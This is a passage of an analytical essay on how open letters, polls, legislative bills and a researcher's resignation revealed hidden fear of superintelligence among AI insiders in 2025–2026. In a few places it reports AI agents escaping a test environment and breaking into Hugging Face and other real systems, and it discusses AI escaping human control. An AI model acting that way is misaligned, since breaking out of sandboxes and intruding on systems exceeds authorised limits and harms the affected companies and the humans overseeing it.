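| Develop it only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe | 34% |
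| Answers the firm classed as ambiguous | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | about 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% |
| Remainder | about 4% |

The first two rows come from Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Transformer's publisher receives money from the institute. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes 16 per cent as "bought in" to development. The 11 per cent is that figure minus those who wanted development as quickly as possible.

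Max Tegmark, the institute's president, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He apparently reached this figure by counting everyone except the 5 per cent in the fifth row. That includes people who were content for companies to carry on as normal and people with no clear view. The 64 per cent figure, which the institute also publicised, is sounder but combines two positions. Nearly half of these respondents wanted a permanent ban, which goes further than the statement. The rest wanted confirmation of safety, which is close to the statement's first condition, although the firm's description of this option does not mention a scientific consensus.

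The wording probably affected the answers. Before giving their views, respondents read that superhuman AI could outmanoeuvre human organisations, and that many researchers thought it might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The description also mentioned enormous benefits, and respondents rated six reasons to develop the technology and six reasons not to. The briefing covered both sides, but many respondents were introduced to the subject only minutes before they had to decide about it. People asked without preparation might have been less sure.

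People also tended to agree with whatever regulation the firm suggested. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73 per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development and about as many supported testing like that for medicines, while 64 per cent supported an immediate pause. Regulation "like software", presumably much lighter, was among the three most popular approaches. The poll is good evidence that few Americans wanted an unregulated race, but weaker evidence that most had settled on a ban.

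The firm didn't ask respondents what they thought other Americans wanted, so the poll cannot show whether opponents of superintelligence believed they were alone. It did find that 67 per cent expected someone to develop superhuman AI. Since 64 per cent wanted a ban or a delay, at least 31 per cent must have held both views (64 + 67 − 100).

### Seventy thousand names

A politician learns different things from a list of a few hundred experts and a list of 71,390 people. The experts' names are evidence about the danger, because experts know the technology and risk their reputations if they are wrong about it. Another 10,000 signatures from the public add almost nothing to that evidence, but they show that some people care enough to put their names to a ban, which matters to a politician who needs votes.

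The list is a worse measure of public opinion than the poll, though. Its signatories chose themselves, and even counted worldwide they number fewer than a tenth of the people in an average American congressional district. The poll covers a more representative group, but because it is anonymous, a legislator can't learn from it who would defend her for proposing a ban.

The famous names from outside science also help because a person's threshold for speaking out depends on who has already spoken, as well as how many. Suppose a Republican will speak against superintelligence only after two prominent conservatives have done so. A thousand more professors will not persuade her, but Bannon and Beck might. Their names could put off a Democrat, who may need to see Rice's. By publishing the names together, the institute let each party see that the other had not yet claimed the issue.

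The White House was not persuaded. Transformer noted that White House AI adviser David Sacks had accused an Anthropic executive of "fear-mongering" the week before.

### Objections to the prohibition

Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argued that nobody could turn the sentence into a good law. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate hosted by Shapira, he imagined a system that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, sped up several sciences and surpassed every lawyer and programmer. He expected such a system by about 2030. He thought it could exist without the dangers Tegmark feared, but that a law defining superintelligence might ban it anyway.

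Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence. Regulators would list the harms that society won't accept, such as helping terrorists to make biological weapons or escaping human control. A company would then have to convince independent experts that its system was safe enough, as drug makers must before selling a medicine. Ball observed that this was a licensing regime, and doubted that it would stay limited to catastrophes. He said that industries threatened by AI would, for example, press the regulator to block systems that eliminate jobs.

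Russell also played down the word "prohibition", describing the proposal in the institute's announcement as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. A requirement that no company can yet meet does amount to a ban for now, but Russell's description would not help a politician who wanted to forbid superintelligence permanently. The statement's supporters still disagreed about what policy it called for.

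The conditions for lifting the prohibition are also vague. The statement does not specify how many scientists make a broad consensus, who would count them, or how much public support is "strong". Ball thought the requirement for scientific consensus might be self-defeating, because researchers can't find out whether a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of one. If governments allowed only one approved group to do that work, the group would have a dangerous monopoly. He said he would have kept quiet if the statement had just said "never". This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, because he had taken the conditions for a concession to people like Ball.

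Tegmark's independent experts come closest to an answer. A panel can reach a decision even when a profession is split, and governments know how to appoint one. But a panel's approval is easier to obtain than broad scientific consensus, so a government that adopted his scheme would be setting a weaker condition than the one the signatories endorsed.

Critics also asked who would enforce a ban. Ball doubted that governments would cooperate, and Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, predicted that China would ignore the rules while American companies obeyed them. The statement includes no enforcement plan. The writer Scott Alexander defended the omission, arguing that people can first make it common knowledge that they care about something and then work out specific plans. Tegmark pointed out that campaigners demanded an end to child labour before anybody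 had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to implement. He seems right, since an inspector can visit a factory in her own country, but a ban on superintelligence might fail because of one laboratory abroad. This is a reason to doubt that the policy would work, but it doesn't show that announcing support for it was a mistake.

### Calls for a ban in the British Parliament

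In December 2025 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a law "making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal" in the LabourList article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). In the House of Lords on 29 January 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the government what plans it had for an international moratorium. The Bishop of Hereford called a moratorium "the only safe way forward". Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought it highly desirable but impossible in the short term with Trump in the White House, and Lord Tarassenko thought it unenforceable. They disagreed about whether a moratorium could work, but nobody treated the idea as absurd.

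None of the first five speakers mentioned the October statement. Hunt cited a recent warning by Dario Amodei, a report by the government's AI Security Institute and Hassabis's remark at Davos. Lord Strasburger cited a 2022 survey in which, he said, a majority of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The median answer to AI Impacts' main questions that year was 5 per cent, so unless he had another question in mind, he overestimated how worried researchers were. Officials who hear mainly from campaigners may well do the same, whereas open letters are supposed to correct underestimates of that worry.

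Hunt thanked ControlAI, a campaign group that wants superintelligence banned, for its support. Lord Fairfax of Cameron had thanked it three weeks earlier when he opened a debate on the safety of advanced AI, also recorded by Hansard (2026). ControlAI's lobbying, rather than the statement, could well explain these speeches. This lobbying resembles the search for hidden support that Kuran described as a role of political leaders.

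By the end of July 2026, more than 125 British lawmakers had backed ControlAI's campaign to have superintelligence recognised as a threat to national and global security (Fortune, 2026). On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prohibit superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that a week later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill. Fewer lawmakers may have signed the letter because it is easier to acknowledge a danger than to endorse a remedy, but the campaign had also had longer to collect names.

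The government answered that a ban was not the right approach. The bill was due for its second reading on 13 November. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, it was unlikely to get much further without government support.

### Calls for a ban in Congress

Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, is the serving American legislator most directly linked to the statement, and thezvi lists him among its signatories. He urged policymakers to consider the danger "raised by these leading thinkers". As the theory predicts, he was responding to other people's names, but his comment did not call for a ban.

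Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would ban superintelligence permanently, whereas the October signatories would lift the prohibition under certain conditions. It would also pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal department had set rules. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version generally covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and some reckless violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

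The American and British bills deal differently with Ball's objection about definitions. The American bill covers AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, which could include the useful system Ball imagined, as well as AI able to destroy or disempower humanity. The British bill defines superintelligence as AI able to threaten national security by neutralising or circumventing human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). This definition is based on potential damage, so it is closer to Tegmark's approach and would probably cover fewer systems, though somebody would still have to judge what a system could do before anyone built it.

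Sanders and Casar based their case on recent events. Their announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, mentions AI systems that had hacked into computers, created new viruses and automated research, but does not name the October statement. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! "Çernobil boyutunda felaket" uyarısı geldi* credits this incident in particular with raising lawmakers' awareness. The incident probably explains much of the urgency in September, but it can't explain Sobel's article or the Lords debates, which came at least six months earlier.

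In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI founder Andrea Miotti cites the October letter as a sign of growing political momentum, but credits an Anthropic engineer's resignation in September 2026 with getting lawmakers' attention. Miotti was in a good position to know what had moved legislators, since his group wrote the British bill and advised on the American one. But he is a campaigner, and may have picked whichever event was freshest in readers' minds.

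The October signatories came from both the left and the right, but the sponsors of the American bill were an independent senator and House Democrats. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026) attacked the bill as a socialist import from Britain and asked who would enforce a worldwide ban. Vice President J.D. Vance told AI companies to stop if they were "building Frankenstein", Miotti reports, but the administration opposed even compulsory licences for new models. The Future of Life Institute kept trying to unite the two sides. In March 2026 it announced the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a set of principles shared by conservative, progressive and civil society groups, which brought in organisations as well as famous individuals.

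Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and one of the bill's original backers, wrote on X in early November that a pause and "a ban on artificial superintelligence" should top her party's agenda "on day 1". She evidently did not expect this to embarrass her colleagues. Later that month she said these measures could not wait until 2027. In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, she asked how many more engineers and scientists at the leading AI companies would need to warn Congress before it acted. She was appealing to the judgement of company insiders, very few of whom had signed the October statement.

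## The July 2026 letter from employees of AI companies

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a joint statement about preparing to slow AI development. Two years earlier, only 13 current and former employees had signed a letter asking those companies to let their staff criticise them, and six of the 13 withheld their names. Speaking up may have become much less risky since then, or the 2026 signatories may have said something that was never very risky to say.

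### What it cost to speak in 2024

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to agree never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's equity, and OpenAI dropped the terms.

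In Granovetter's model, people who have recently resigned tend to speak early, but OpenAI's terms let the company punish them for it. The agreement was secret, so an outsider who noticed that few former employees criticised OpenAI couldn't tell whether they were satisfied or had signed it.

The 13 employees published their letter, known as "Right to Warn", a few weeks later. They came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to The Hill, and wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns". They asked companies to stop making agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to support a culture of open criticism. They also wanted protection from retaliation, as the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed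 anonymously.

The letter is some of the best evidence that people in the industry were holding back their worries. The signatories described the pressure while they were still under it, rather than claiming to have felt it once the worry had become respectable. But 13 people can't show how many of their colleagues felt the same way.

Readers learn from an anonymous signature that one more insider is worried, provided they trust whoever checked it. The signature is less useful to a colleague who is deciding whether to speak. Suppose an engineer at OpenAI will criticise the company only if three colleagues do so openly, and she reads that four have signed anonymously. Everyone else who reads the letter learns this too, so the number can become common knowledge. But she doesn't know whom to approach, and none of her colleagues is speaking openly, so she stays quiet. The missing names may even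 make her more cautious, because they suggest that people who know the company well expect it to retaliate.

### A request for the means to slow down

The July 2026 statement, Pacing the Frontier (2026), is three short paragraphs long. Its signatories say that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of progress outrunning people's ability to understand or control the results. They add that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to back international work on tools, some technical and some for governance, with which people could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

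The letter would not require anyone to slow down yet. The signatories do not describe the tools, say who would decide to use them, or specify how dangerous AI would have to become before they were used. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the laboratories want neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told her that many signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause".

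Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, wrote that the signatories had urged the government to slow the pace of development. As in May 2023, news coverage attributed to them a stronger position than the one they had signed.

The letter's conditional wording let people sign who disagreed about almost everything else. Dean Ball, who had argued against the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence before joining OpenAI, signed it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi quotes him as saying that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good if done carelessly, but he signed because he would rather have researchers plan it than have governments improvise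 it in a crisis.

Their reasoning resembles a decision about insurance. Let *p* be the chance that the world will need to slow AI development, *B* the benefit of having the tools ready if it does, and *c* the cost of preparing them. Preparing is worthwhile when

*pB* > *c*

or, equivalently, when *p* is greater than *c*/*B*. If the benefit would be a hundred times the cost, anyone who puts the chance above 1 per cent has a reason to sign. A signature therefore doesn't reveal whether someone considers the danger remote or nearly certain. The cost *c* includes more than money, however. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, a newer AI company, warned that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI into too few hands. He signed to encourage people to find a better design before they need one.

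### Collecting the names

Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reports that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, Bloomberg was the first to report that the letter was circulating before its publication.

There appears to be no public account of how the organisers gathered the first thousand names or whether they told the people they asked to sign the running total. This matters because an engineer who knew 800 others had signed took a much smaller risk than one who thought she might be among the first 20. Either way, outsiders first saw a list that was already long, as in May 2023.

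The statement was open to employees of frontier AI companies. The organisers interpreted this broadly, and the list of signatories includes recruiters, sales staff and a researcher at the non-profit EleutherAI. People could sign anonymously and add comments in a personal capacity. One OpenAI employee, known online as roon, said he had signed with his real name but the organisers preferred to print his pseudonym.

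A copy of the list made on launch day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones, or 24 per cent. The anonymous share of "Right to Warn" had been 46 per cent. Four companies supplied nearly all the signatures:

| Employer | Signatories on 28 July | Share of the list | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | Endorsed the statement |
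| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | Endorsed the statement |
| Google | 191 | 17% | Had not replied to CNN |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | Declined to comment to CNN |
| Others | 18 | 2% | |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of the company's co-founders signed the letter. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI, also signed. thezvi remarked that xAI was conspicuously absent.

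These are small fractions of the companies' workforces. thezvi quotes a rough calculation by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures on the evening of the launch with employee numbers from LinkedIn. About 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Some of the Google signatories work outside DeepMind, so the last figure is probably too high. As with the earlier letters, not signing is weak evidence of what an employee believes.

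The total had reached 1,224 by the next day, and the software developer Simon Willison later gave it as 1,324. So at least 85 per cent of the signatories signed before publication or on the first day. If the published names had set off a large cascade, many more employees should have joined afterwards. The organisers may already have reached most of those willing to sign, or employees who saw more than a thousand names may have decided that theirs would add nothing.

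### Approval from above

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement after it came out. OpenAI said that AI might at some point advance so fast that the world would need to pace it, and offered to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said that its own research pointed to the need for such tools.

Employees usually hesitate to sign a public letter because their employer might object. Here two employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were in favour, and their employees probably expected this. Altman told reporters the day after publication that OpenAI had helped to shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In early June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, so its employees were signing something close to company policy, and those who knew this had little reason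 to fear for their jobs.

If approval from management made signing safer, more people should have signed where management approved. Trask's percentages fit this, with Anthropic well ahead of Google. But Anthropic has also long presented itself as concerned with safety and may employ more people who worry about AI, so it could have been ahead even if nobody had feared retaliation.

The anonymous signatures are a better test, because everyone on the list wanted to sign and only had to choose whether to be named. On akrolsmir's copy, more than a quarter of Google's signatories withheld their names, compared with fewer than a quarter of all the others. The difference is modest but in the expected direction. More than a hundred people at Anthropic and OpenAI stayed anonymous even though their companies supported the letter. Some may have worried about future employers or online abuse, and others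 may dislike publicity.

Approval explains much less at Meta. The Next Web reports that on the day Zhao's signature appeared, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that his rivals' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Zhao and Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, nevertheless signed under their own names. Signing was easier because the letter did not criticise Meta or require anything of it. Song commented that deliberate pacing was a potentially extreme measure that might never be needed, and that building the capacity for it was separate from deciding to use it.

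The mild request probably did more than the endorsements to attract so many signatures. Only fifteen current employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had backed the October 2025 prohibition, which would have stopped work their companies were doing. Part of the increase must be due to events in the following nine months, including rapid progress in automating research and, a week before the July letter, OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. But the mild request let people sign even if they still did not favour a pause, which these events cannot explain. It also made the endorsements possible, because it is hard to imagine OpenAI endorsing a letter that told it to stop training models.

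Endorsing the letter required very little of the companies at the time. They did not have to delay a model, and they might welcome a slowdown if the US government ever imposed one on their competitors too. But the endorsement limited what they could argue later. After July, a politician who proposed preparing for a slowdown could quote OpenAI in support, and OpenAI could hardly call the idea absurd.

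### What the signatories left unsaid

thezvi concluded that many employees are "terrified" of what might happen next. Some certainly are, but this comes from their comments and not from the statement. By the end of launch day, 70 signatories had added comments, 65 of them under their own names. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic described building machines smarter than humans without knowing how to control them as "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

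In their comments, Edwards-Appell and Carroll went well beyond anything their companies had endorsed, so the comments are better evidence of conviction than their signatures. Employees of at least some companies could evidently voice frank criticism under their own names, and only five of the 267 anonymous signatories left a comment. One of the five, at Anthropic, wrote that insiders were debating whether AI would be advancing itself beyond human control in two years or in four. This is a claim about what colleagues say in private, but it comes from one person whom readers cannot question.

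Other signatories were much calmer. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* observed that signing did not mean agreement. Because the people who commented chose to do so and make up only 6 per cent of the list, their views can't be used to estimate what the rest believe.

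The July 2026 statement describes the danger as losing the ability to understand or control AI. It does not mention extinction or give a probability for any outcome, so the list of signatures doesn't show how many of the 1,134 signatories think AI might kill everyone. It does name first steps toward a remedy, which the May 2023 statement on extinction left out.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about extinction from AI for many years, thought this omission was the letter's main fault. The signatories begin by saying that AI could help create a better future but that this is "not guaranteed". Soares found this a strange description of a field whose experts, by his account, disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is between 2 and 20 per cent or above 90. He argued that the authorities would close a bridge if engineers disagreed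 like that about its safety. He also thought the phrase "emerging risks" would let the public imagine today's security problems while signatories privately meant the end of humanity.

If Soares is right about what the signatories meant, some of them falsified their preferences by publicly signing a milder version of what they believed, though Sawyer and Hadfield evidently meant roughly what they signed. Soares proposed that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". thezvi agreed with him about the danger but thought the word "stop" would have lost the organisers many signatures. The organisers of the May 2023 statement had faced a similar trade-off when they left out any remedy.

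### Whether colleagues learned anything

Some employees signed to let each other know their views. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once people at labs in China and the United States saw that the others also wanted to slow down.

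Employees of Google and OpenAI used similar reasoning in an earlier letter about military AI. They accused the government of dividing the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

*Pacing the Frontier* showed a worried engineer at Google that hundreds of people at Anthropic and OpenAI would publicly support preparing for a slowdown. She could look up their names, and they could look up hers if she signed. Chwe's theory suggests that a letter is most useful among employees of rival companies like these. But the list did not show which of them would accept a slowdown that included their own company. It also did little to support Klingner's hope about China, because four American companies supplied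 98 per cent of the names.

### Objections from outside

The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories slowed down. The signatories had partly conceded the point by asking for an international effort, but did not explain how to persuade China to join. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, criticized the people in charge, writing, "They could just stop."

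The signatories answer that competition discourages any company from slowing down alone, but Sinofsky still has a point about the executives among them. Amodei could have said exactly what Anthropic would give up if its competitors did the same, but the statement left it to the US government to act next. Schulman also wanted the laboratories to start designing mechanisms without waiting for the government. Stephanie Chan of Google noted that antitrust rules can hinder competitors from coordinating.

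Critics also revived the suspicion that large companies want regulation to keep out smaller ones. The Next Web described this as an accusation, not a proven motive. A request for unspecified tools is weak evidence of that motive, because the effect on smaller companies depends on what the government builds.

The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* attacked the organisers instead. It linked the leaders of Guidelight and the funders of Encode AI to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has put much of its money into AI safety. The article portrays the letter as part of a premeditated campaign for a government-mandated slowdown. These connections may well have influenced whom the organisers invited to sign and how they worded the text. But every open letter needs organisers, and their funding does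 not show that the signatories were insincere.

The letter's influence on officials is uncertain. The Next Web reports that Congressman Ted Lieu connected it to his proposal for an AI "kill switch", but The Stanford Review says he introduced the bill five days before the letter appeared. One commenter on thezvi's article, who claimed to speak to policymakers occasionally, said that such letters give officials cover to take a wider variety of actions. Another expected little from a letter to the government and thought employees had more influence when they pressured their own managers.

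On 4 September, state legislators who had led the passage of AI safety laws wrote to the companies directly in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They used the employees' phrase about pacing the frontier but reversed the request, asking the companies themselves to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing AI development.

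## The September 2026 resignation and the statements that followed

On 8 September, four days after the state legislators wrote to the companies, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of text, images and code. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

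He also accused people in the industry of something very close to preference falsification. Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* quotes him as writing that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by 2030 or so. He added that many executives and senior researchers, whom he did not name, phrase things in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he rejects the label "whistleblower" because he revealed no company secrets and only said in public what AI researchers discuss among themselves.

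### Who spoke and when

Other people in the industry started agreeing with him within hours. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces several of their posts with timestamps. The times below are measured from Coxon's post about private fear.

| Speaker | Position | Time after Coxon | What they wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Leads alignment science at Anthropic | 1 h 23 min | The chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade is above 10% |
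| Jason Wolfe | Technical staff, OpenAI | 4 h 38 min | Unsure about literal extinction, but the pace is "frankly terrifying" |
| Anna Wang | Technical staff, Anthropic | 16 h 11 min | Coxon's view is "a common sentiment amongst my peers" |
| Drake Thomas | Technical staff, Anthropic | 21 h 20 min | He would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of survival |

Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, also wrote that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC on 9 September that 10 per cent was a reasonable estimate of the chance of extinction. The next day, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that the safety researcher Paul Christiano now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

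On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a long essay calling for slower development of advanced AI. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes him as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon backed the call for a slowdown. On 16 September, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, signed a letter describing the situation as an emergency. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's superintelligence laboratory, published his own warning on 22 November.

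Most of the famous people on this list had said similar things before. Hinton, Altman, Amodei and Musk had warned publicly about the danger by the end of May 2023, and Christiano had written an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016. At Anthropic, Elizabeth Edwards-Appell had already been just as blunt under her own name in July.

Unlike Hinton, Coxon was little known, and a former colleague described him to the newspaper as a "normal researcher" with the typical concerns of people who know the technology. An outsider could therefore learn more about ordinary employees from him than from Hinton. The posts by Wang, Thomas and Wolfe are informative for the same reason, though any of them may have said the same thing earlier to a smaller audience.

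### How well a preference cascade fits

As Granovetter's model predicts, the first person to speak, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had worked at Anthropic for four months, and that employees must stay for six before they own any of their stock. He still gave up all of his stock by leaving, but this also meant that Anthropic had nothing to take back.

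Hubinger fits less well, because he answered within an hour and a half while working for a company Coxon had just accused. But he probably risked less than most employees would have, because worrying about AI is his job, he said he believed Anthropic was "trying its best", and Anthropic had endorsed the July letter about preparing for a slowdown. Turner had been free to speak since June, but he either waited for Coxon or spoke earlier without attracting much notice.

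Three of the four current employees in the table worked at Anthropic, and none worked at Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had complained in July about his rivals' talk of doom. Alexandr Wang of Meta spoke last, ten weeks after the others. This order is roughly what one would expect if people speak sooner where management tolerates it, or if Anthropic employs more worried people.

A cascade should also speed up as it goes on, but four posts are too few to show whether this happened. The gaps between them were about one and a half, three, eleven and a half, and five hours, and the longest probably included a night's sleep in California. Zeteo collected statements from nine people in 72 hours, but it was choosing striking examples, not counting everyone who spoke. A daily count of employees' posts would be a better test, but nobody appears to have published one. Since 1,134 employees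 had already signed a milder statement in July, the change in September was mainly in how bluntly people spoke.

The theory also predicts that if pluralistic ignorance had kept researchers quiet, some of them would have been surprised to discover what their colleagues thought. None of those who spoke reported such surprise. Coxon told the newspaper that the response had surprised him, but he was referring to the size of his audience. Anna Wang said that the view was common among her peers, and Coxon said he had heard it from executives and senior researchers. The laboratories seem to have resembled the accountant's office in Chwe's story, where everyone knew but nobody said so in front of outsiders.

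Several speakers implied that they had held their views for a long time. Coxon had feared AI for years, but his resignation also reflects new information about how fast it was improving and how little governments were doing. He read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school and worried about the subject while working at OpenAI. But he assumed then that governments would coordinate a slowdown if one became necessary, and a friend failed to persuade him to leave pretraining. Meanwhile, AI improved at mathematics much faster than he had anticipated.

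All of these statements were made after the event, and Kuran advises treating such testimony with caution. They can be checked against the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, in which about half of the researchers anonymously put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10 per cent or more. Hubinger's figure is a stronger claim because it covers extinction alone and a single decade, but it is not wildly different from those anonymous answers. The survey therefore supports the idea that people held such views before September, but it does not show that executives were disguising them in interviews. The evidence for that is still Coxon's word and the agreement of a few colleagues.

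### New evidence

Some people had new reasons to be afraid. OpenAI had admitted in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Free Press Journal reports that in the week Coxon resigned, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of its models breaking into real systems during security tests. OpenAI had also announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe moving fluids.

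The Hugging Face incident can't explain the timing by itself, since seven weeks passed before Coxon's posts, but it could have made people more receptive to them. Coxon himself mentioned the attack as one of the "warning shots" that he said had made agreements between American laboratories to control the pace more viable. On his account, the incident changed what he thought competitors would accept. This second-order belief would matter to someone in an assurance game even if the incident had taught him nothing new about the danger.

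The Royal Society letter is the clearest case of people changing their minds. Times Higher Education reports that its signatories, eventually almost 200 researchers, told the academy's president, Paul Nurse, that models from OpenAI and Anthropic now matched the best human mathematicians in many parts of the subject. This progress "in our domain of expertise" persuaded them not to dismiss former employees' warnings as hype. They asked the Royal Society to tell the government and the media that this was an emergency.

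These mathematicians had heard a warning, seen evidence they were unusually qualified to judge, and come to believe the warning. They did not claim to have been secretly worried for years, so Kuran's theory is not needed to explain their change of view. They also argued that systems so good at mathematics were probably comparably strong in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, where the signatories had less expertise. The AI researcher Lambert (2026) argues in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that current models are superhuman at some mathematical and programming tasks but severely limited in intuition and creativity.

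Alexandr Wang also relied on a mathematical result. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpoge announced that he had used Anthropic's Claude to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. According to Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, the proof passed several important computer checks, and independent mathematicians thought it almost certainly valid. Two days later Wang wrote that models would probably automate AI research and improve themselves, because that research was far less demanding than such a proof.

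TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Alexandr Wang as finding it "hard to imagine" that people could control unconstrained self-improvement. His essay could support almost any explanation of why he spoke out, because he cited a new result, worked for a company that had been slow to join in, and admitted that leaders of other laboratories had already said much of it, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). The point he claimed to add was that the industry's present path was not inevitable.

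### Why this resignation spread

By 13 September Coxon's thread had 169 million views, which paddo puts at 28 times the reach of Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI. Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, left in 2024 and also complained publicly about safety. If insiders had been warning people for years, something other than the warning must explain the difference in reach.

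Lambert thinks earlier resignations had little effect because people outside the industry were not ready to listen, and that the Hugging Face incident and the Navier–Stokes result changed this. Coxon, he writes, "stumbled into this new powder keg". This explanation does not require the researchers to have become any braver.

Lambert's explanation accounts for the difference between Coxon and Leike better than preference falsification does, but it accounts less well for what employees did. A primed public can explain why a post became popular, but not why the head of alignment science at Anthropic publicly agreed with it. The two explanations can also be combined, since an employee may find it easier to speak when she expects the public to take her seriously.

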